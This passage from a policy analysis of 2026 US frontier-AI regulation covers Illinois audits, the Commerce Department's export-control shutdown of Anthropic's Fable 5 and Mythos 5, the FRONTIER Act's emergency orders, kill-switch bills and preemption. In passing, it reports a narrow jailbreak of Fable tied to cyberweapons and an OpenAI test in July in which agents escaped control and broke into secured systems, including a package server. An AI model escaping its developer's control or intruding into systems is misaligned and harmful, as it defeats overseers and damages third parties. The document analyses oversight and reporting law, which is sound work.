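Who chooses the auditor probably matters most, because a company that can replace its auditor can punish it for honesty without breaking any rule about payment. The state could assign auditors from an approved list. If too few auditors are available, it could adopt part of ARI's plan for a mature market, in which the developer picks one verifier for each kind of risk and the government assigns another. Comparing the two reports would expose a lenient auditor, though the developer would have to accommodate two audit teams.

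Developers can reasonably be expected to pay for the audits, since taxpayers did not create the risk, but they do not have to pay the auditors directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act. It could collect the auditors' fees the same way and pay the auditors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.

A short amendment could require developers to give the state the full audit report. The act does not require this now, but its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold unredacted reports, because it exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. Officials would still need the expertise to understand the report and the security to prevent its theft.

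The legislature's hardest decision would be what should follow a bad report. It could require the developer to correct a material failure by a fixed date, and to suspend the affected activity if the auditor could not confirm the repair. Lawmakers would not have to name the activity in advance, because the auditor's report would identify it. The developer would need a quick way to challenge a mistaken finding, since a pause could cost it far more than a fine. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and did not let it fly again for 20 months. If an Illinois auditor reported a first failure as serious as Boeing's, the attorney general could ask a court under the act to fine the developer up to $1 million.

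## Federal restrictions without a statute, and the bills before Congress

Illinois can fine a frontier developer but cannot take its models out of use. In June 2026 the federal government, which had no statute on AI, came close to taking two of Anthropic's models out of use within hours by applying export controls to them. Several proposals in Congress would replace such improvised action with written rules. They differ mainly in how serious a danger must be before someone can order a stop, and in who makes that decision.

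### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most advanced models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its newest model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

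On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its model Fable 5 and the model's restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to switch off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It did so the same night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

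The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The procedure did not require an independent party to decide which account was right.

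The order lasted 18 days. In a letter dated 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Meanwhile, the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, though published accounts mention no legal order. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

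### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control the goods and technology that American companies may send abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia, but Rozenshtein notes that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

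It is doubtful that someone who uses a model over the internet receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the original code.

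Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all foreigners from all uses. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters did not think existing law went that far.

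The letter contained little reasoning for Anthropic to contest. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Rozenshtein called it "standardless". Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later, leaving the court little reason to rule on it.

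### Discretion and its critics

Law professors had criticised this style of government before the June orders. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes it as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

The events of June largely support them. The letter was confidential, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the order took effect. The government reversed the policy in less than three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach "volatile". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's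 export controls*, 2026).

There were also signs of favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to rival models with similar hacking abilities. But it soon put pressure on OpenAI too, so a grudge against Anthropic doesn't fully explain the government's actions.

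Defenders of discretion can argue that it is fast, since the June order took effect within hours. Officials can also act on a danger that legislators did not foresee, such as the July break-in, which California officials thought fell outside SB 53.

This is a good argument for broad powers, but not for acting without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. A statute can let an official act first and explain within days. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, if it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

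Officials also need information to use their discretion. Anthropic showed the government its model before release, and the government then shut the model down, so other developers may volunteer less. Without an early report, no official could have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Even with one, the June order would have been a poor tool, because it controlled who could use a model, and OpenAI's American staff could have kept running the same test.

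### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Trahan's office.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a model trigger with two company triggers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

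| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
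| Very large | A frontier developer that, over 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The spending figures resemble the company trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Alder, the invented developer that spends $1.4 billion a year, would spend $4.2 billion over 36 months. If it also had enough revenue, it would count as a large developer and need an auditor, but it would need a verifier only if it spent an average of about $3.3 billion a year. The law would not cover Birch, with its small biology model.

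A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules within 180 days and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. If small models became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it did not cover such models.

The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, as in Illinois. The verifier has the harder job of deciding whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Legislators can write such a standard without knowing how to test a model, but it may permit large risks. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The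 expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though its customers and owners receive most of the benefits and other people may suffer the damage.

The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the government could ask for the full report. This improves on Illinois's approach, where officials get a redacted copy. The bill doesn't require the developer to make the corrections a verifier recommends, although the Under Secretary's rules could. It protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it means that a merely careless verifier would risk only its licence.

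The reporting rule would have covered the July break-in, because the bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. Unlike SB 53, it also covers theft of a model's weights without requiring harm. The takeover of OpenAI's package server was discovered on 5 July, and the bill's 72-hour deadline, the same as New York's, could have required a report on it before the attack began. But the bill does not define loss of control, and engineers under pressure would need a definition.

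The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a smaller bill that leaves more to officials. It would give a developer seven days to report an incident and let the responsible Secretary set the thresholds for who must report. If the takeover had been reportable under that bill, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

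Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would expressly allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

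In the June dispute, this procedure would have been fairer but not necessarily quicker. Suppose Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had immediately asked him to lift it. He would have had until 26 June to answer. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing instead, he would have had until 12 July to decide, and would have had to show Anthropic his evidence. The actual order ended on 30 June. The bill would also have barred ordinary court challenges until he issued a final order. He would have had to inform Congress within three days, but would not have had to publish the provisional order.

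To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might get around this by giving another reason, such as the military-intelligence uses cited in the June letter. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The clause also seems to leave officials free to use older laws against smaller dangers, which could give them more discretion over a modest risk than over a grave one.

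Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order against Alder's large model would also cover any model Alder later trained substantially on the large model's answers. This would partly close the gap SB 1047 left for small models trained by large ones, since Alder could not avoid the order simply by moving the dangerous ability into a smaller model.

The July break-in probably would not have met the threshold for an emergency order, even though an order would not require the damage to have happened already. The reporting rule is therefore much easier to trigger than the power to stop a model, which is sensible as long as someone reads the reports.

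Trahan has been rewriting the bill. According to her summary of 19 November, the new version would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The break-in would presumably still be reportable. By the end of November, she had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

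### Other ways to order a stop

The other leading proposals divide the same work differently. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan is a policy framework and Anthropic's draft is a company proposal, so neither is an introduced bill yet.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who judges | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident involving a covered developer's system | Keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down the system, and report incidents | Homeland Security Department | Secretary of Homeland Security |
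| Cantwell framework | A material safety or security incident | Report it promptly | Not set out in Crowell & Moring's summary | Not set out in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk to at least 50 people or of $1 billion in damage | Stop the release or operation of the model if a court orders it | Evaluators overseen by the Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
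| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An AI that meets a list of abilities, and advanced AI development generally | Do not release superintelligence, and pause advanced development | A federal agency that does not yet exist | Congress, through the ban itself |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the summer. According to MeriTalk, the bill would let officials match their response to the severity of an incident and require companies to preserve evidence for investigators. Lieu says the bill is targeted and would not dictate how companies build their models. Crowell & Moring says the federal shutdown power would apply to "certain catastrophic incidents", so the break-in probably would not have triggered it, but the duty to maintain a shutdown system would still have applied.

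Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wants developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards, dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The break-in closely fits the first two descriptions. Her wording is more specific than the FRONTIER Act's about which failures matter, though a bill would still need to define "material" and "promptly".

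Anthropic shared its draft privately with lawmakers, and it leaked in the autumn. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays Politico's report, says the danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack. The headline is slightly misleading, because serious injuries count too and a judge could act before anyone was hurt. The break-in would have met the escape condition, but probably not the threshold for harm.

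Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt anyone would ever use a power with so high a threshold. If the critics are right, the FRONTIER Act has much the same weakness, because its figures are almost identical. The more important difference is that Anthropic would give the decision to a judge. After June, the company has an obvious reason to want protection from a hostile administration, and a judge would provide it. Courts can act within a day in an emergency, but a judge with no technical training would have to choose between conflicting accounts of a flaw like Fable's jailbreak while the model stayed in use.

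The judge would rely on the evaluators, whom the developers could end up paying. The draft would also displace state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated to federal and state lawmakers since June. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the draft went beyond what the company had publicly supported, and that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

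Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Its definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into such systems in July, which would have met at least one criterion, though probably not the whole definition. The bill's ban on releasing superintelligence would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Its pause on advanced development might have stopped the test, because the pause would not need an incident to trigger it.

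A pause avoids the problem of recognising danger in time, but "advanced" would be difficult to define. The pause would last until Congress created a new agency to protect the public. Opponents of regulation could therefore prolong it by blocking the agency, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby Congress to create a weak agency quickly.

According to Crowell & Moring, two other proposals would let people sue developers and operators of AI agents over hacking: Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Such a law would give a firm in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim.

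### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

Some company leaders and officials would leave the technical rules to a new industry body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. But Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in private that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

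Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities. But FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve its work. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to this supervision. An equivalent body for AI would therefore need an agency able to overrule it and a federal law to enforce, and the United States has neither.

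*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the fullest defence of the idea. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body. Its technical staff would write the rules, and separate enforcement staff would inspect companies' work at each stage, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. A company could appeal against a decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

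The agency, which Thomas would build out of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would approve each rule. If the industry body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one itself. This gives companies a reason to produce rules, since they would rather write their own.

Thomas's best argument is about staff. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He would pay them from a charge on companies that sell computing power. An ordinary agency could raise money the same way. He admits that Congress could in theory also give such an agency the same freedom over salaries, but he does not expect this, because Congress has never done it.

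He also argues that a private board can now be more independent than an agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, but only the board could remove a member of Thomas's industry body. Members from outside the industry would outnumber industry members by two or three, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

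That majority is weaker than it looks, because Thomas would let a new member join only with majority support from both the industry members and the independent ones. On a board with five industry seats, three companies' representatives could block every independent candidate they thought too strict. FINRA has many varied members, but Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American frontier developers, so a few companies could control the industry's vote. The agency could limit the damage by writing its own rules, but only if it had experts too.

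Critics also question FINRA's record. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that it can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC's backing. This doesn't show that the SEC would have done better alone. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes more modestly that self-regulation can play a small part in a wider system but cannot replace it. Thomas largely agrees, since his design depends on a statute and a supervisor.

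Thomas's industry body could have covered OpenAI's July tests, because it would inspect companies before release. It would still have needed a rule on isolating agents during a test, and the companies would have helped to write that rule. Until Congress acts, Thomas wants the president to sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which could shield the companies from antitrust law. That version, like the White House Accord, would bind only companies that chose to join.

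### Preemption as a drafting choice

Congress must also decide whether to displace the state laws, keep the stricter ones, or displace them for a fixed period and then reconsider. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

The July bill is narrower but has no end date. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. It would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It would also preserve rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and states' purchasing rules.

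A state might argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it was in force before the federal act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace, so the sponsors evidently intend otherwise. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the laws in the statute.

Another objection in the same critique is that the FRONTIER Act dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protection. Employees could report an incident to the Under Secretary but might lose their jobs for it. In California they might still have some protection, because retaliation is not one of the three subjects that Section 9 takes away from the states. A state power to shut down a model, such as the one California officials recommended in November, is not on the list either, though a court might decide that it conflicted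 with the federal power.

Supporters of displacing state AI laws want companies to follow one set of rules. Obernolte's office says the bill would "prevent a patchwork". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case in its response to Cantwell's framework. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that differing state rules for earlier digital technologies were costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

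That estimate is little help in judging the FRONTIER Act, because it rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which CCIA attributes to businesses adopting AI faster. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, but only a few regulate catastrophic risks from frontier developers. Of those few, California's and Illinois's are so similar that a large company can probably prepare for both at once.

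Opponents fear that Congress will get the rules wrong and prevent anyone else from correcting them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" and described the states as a backstop when Congress stalls. The gap in SB 53 supports his view. California officials proposed a wider definition of a reportable incident within four months of the break-in, but Section 9 would have barred the state from enforcing it. However, a state's mistake can also affect the whole country, because the largest developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

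Trahan's revision would create floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. If the federal reporting deadline were 72 hours and California set one of 48, a company would have to report to California within 48 hours. Under the July bill, only the federal deadline would apply.

The comparison is harder when laws differ in more than one way. A state law might have a stricter deadline but cover fewer events, for example by requiring reports within 48 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allows 72 hours and requires no injury. Drafters could let each stricter provision stand, or have an agency or court compare the laws as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the question of who decides as unresolved. Comparing each provision separately is simpler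 for a court, and it would keep both California's shorter deadline and the wider federal definition.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no authority to displace state law.

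Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The state may have had other reasons too, but its decision suggests that federal pressure can affect state law even when the legal basis for that pressure is uncertain. A federal statute would at least require members of Congress to vote on which state protections to remove.

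### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll and ballot measures are strong evidence of public concern, but they do not show support for any particular safety bill. The poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about electricity prices may have no opinion on incident reports.

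The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and now wants independently verified federal safety standards. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to look into incidents as they happen, using members' contacts in industry and government. Those contacts may help Congress learn faster, but the caucus will again depend partly on the companies for information.

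Congress has not settled which committees will handle AI legislation. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, did not rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would reduce their authority. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. According to Lau and colleagues, Schumer has not said where he stands.

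By early December Congress had passed none of these safety proposals. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since its referral to committee in July. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and bills not passed by then lapse. In October Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Lieu both saw a chance for a targeted bipartisan bill before then, although Lieu doubted a comprehensive one could pass. The year-end defence bill seemed more likely to include restrictions on exporting AI chips to China.

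The president could still block a law next year. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and has written that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan may advance her revision without Obernolte, which would let her keep the stricter state laws but could lose her some of those Republican votes.
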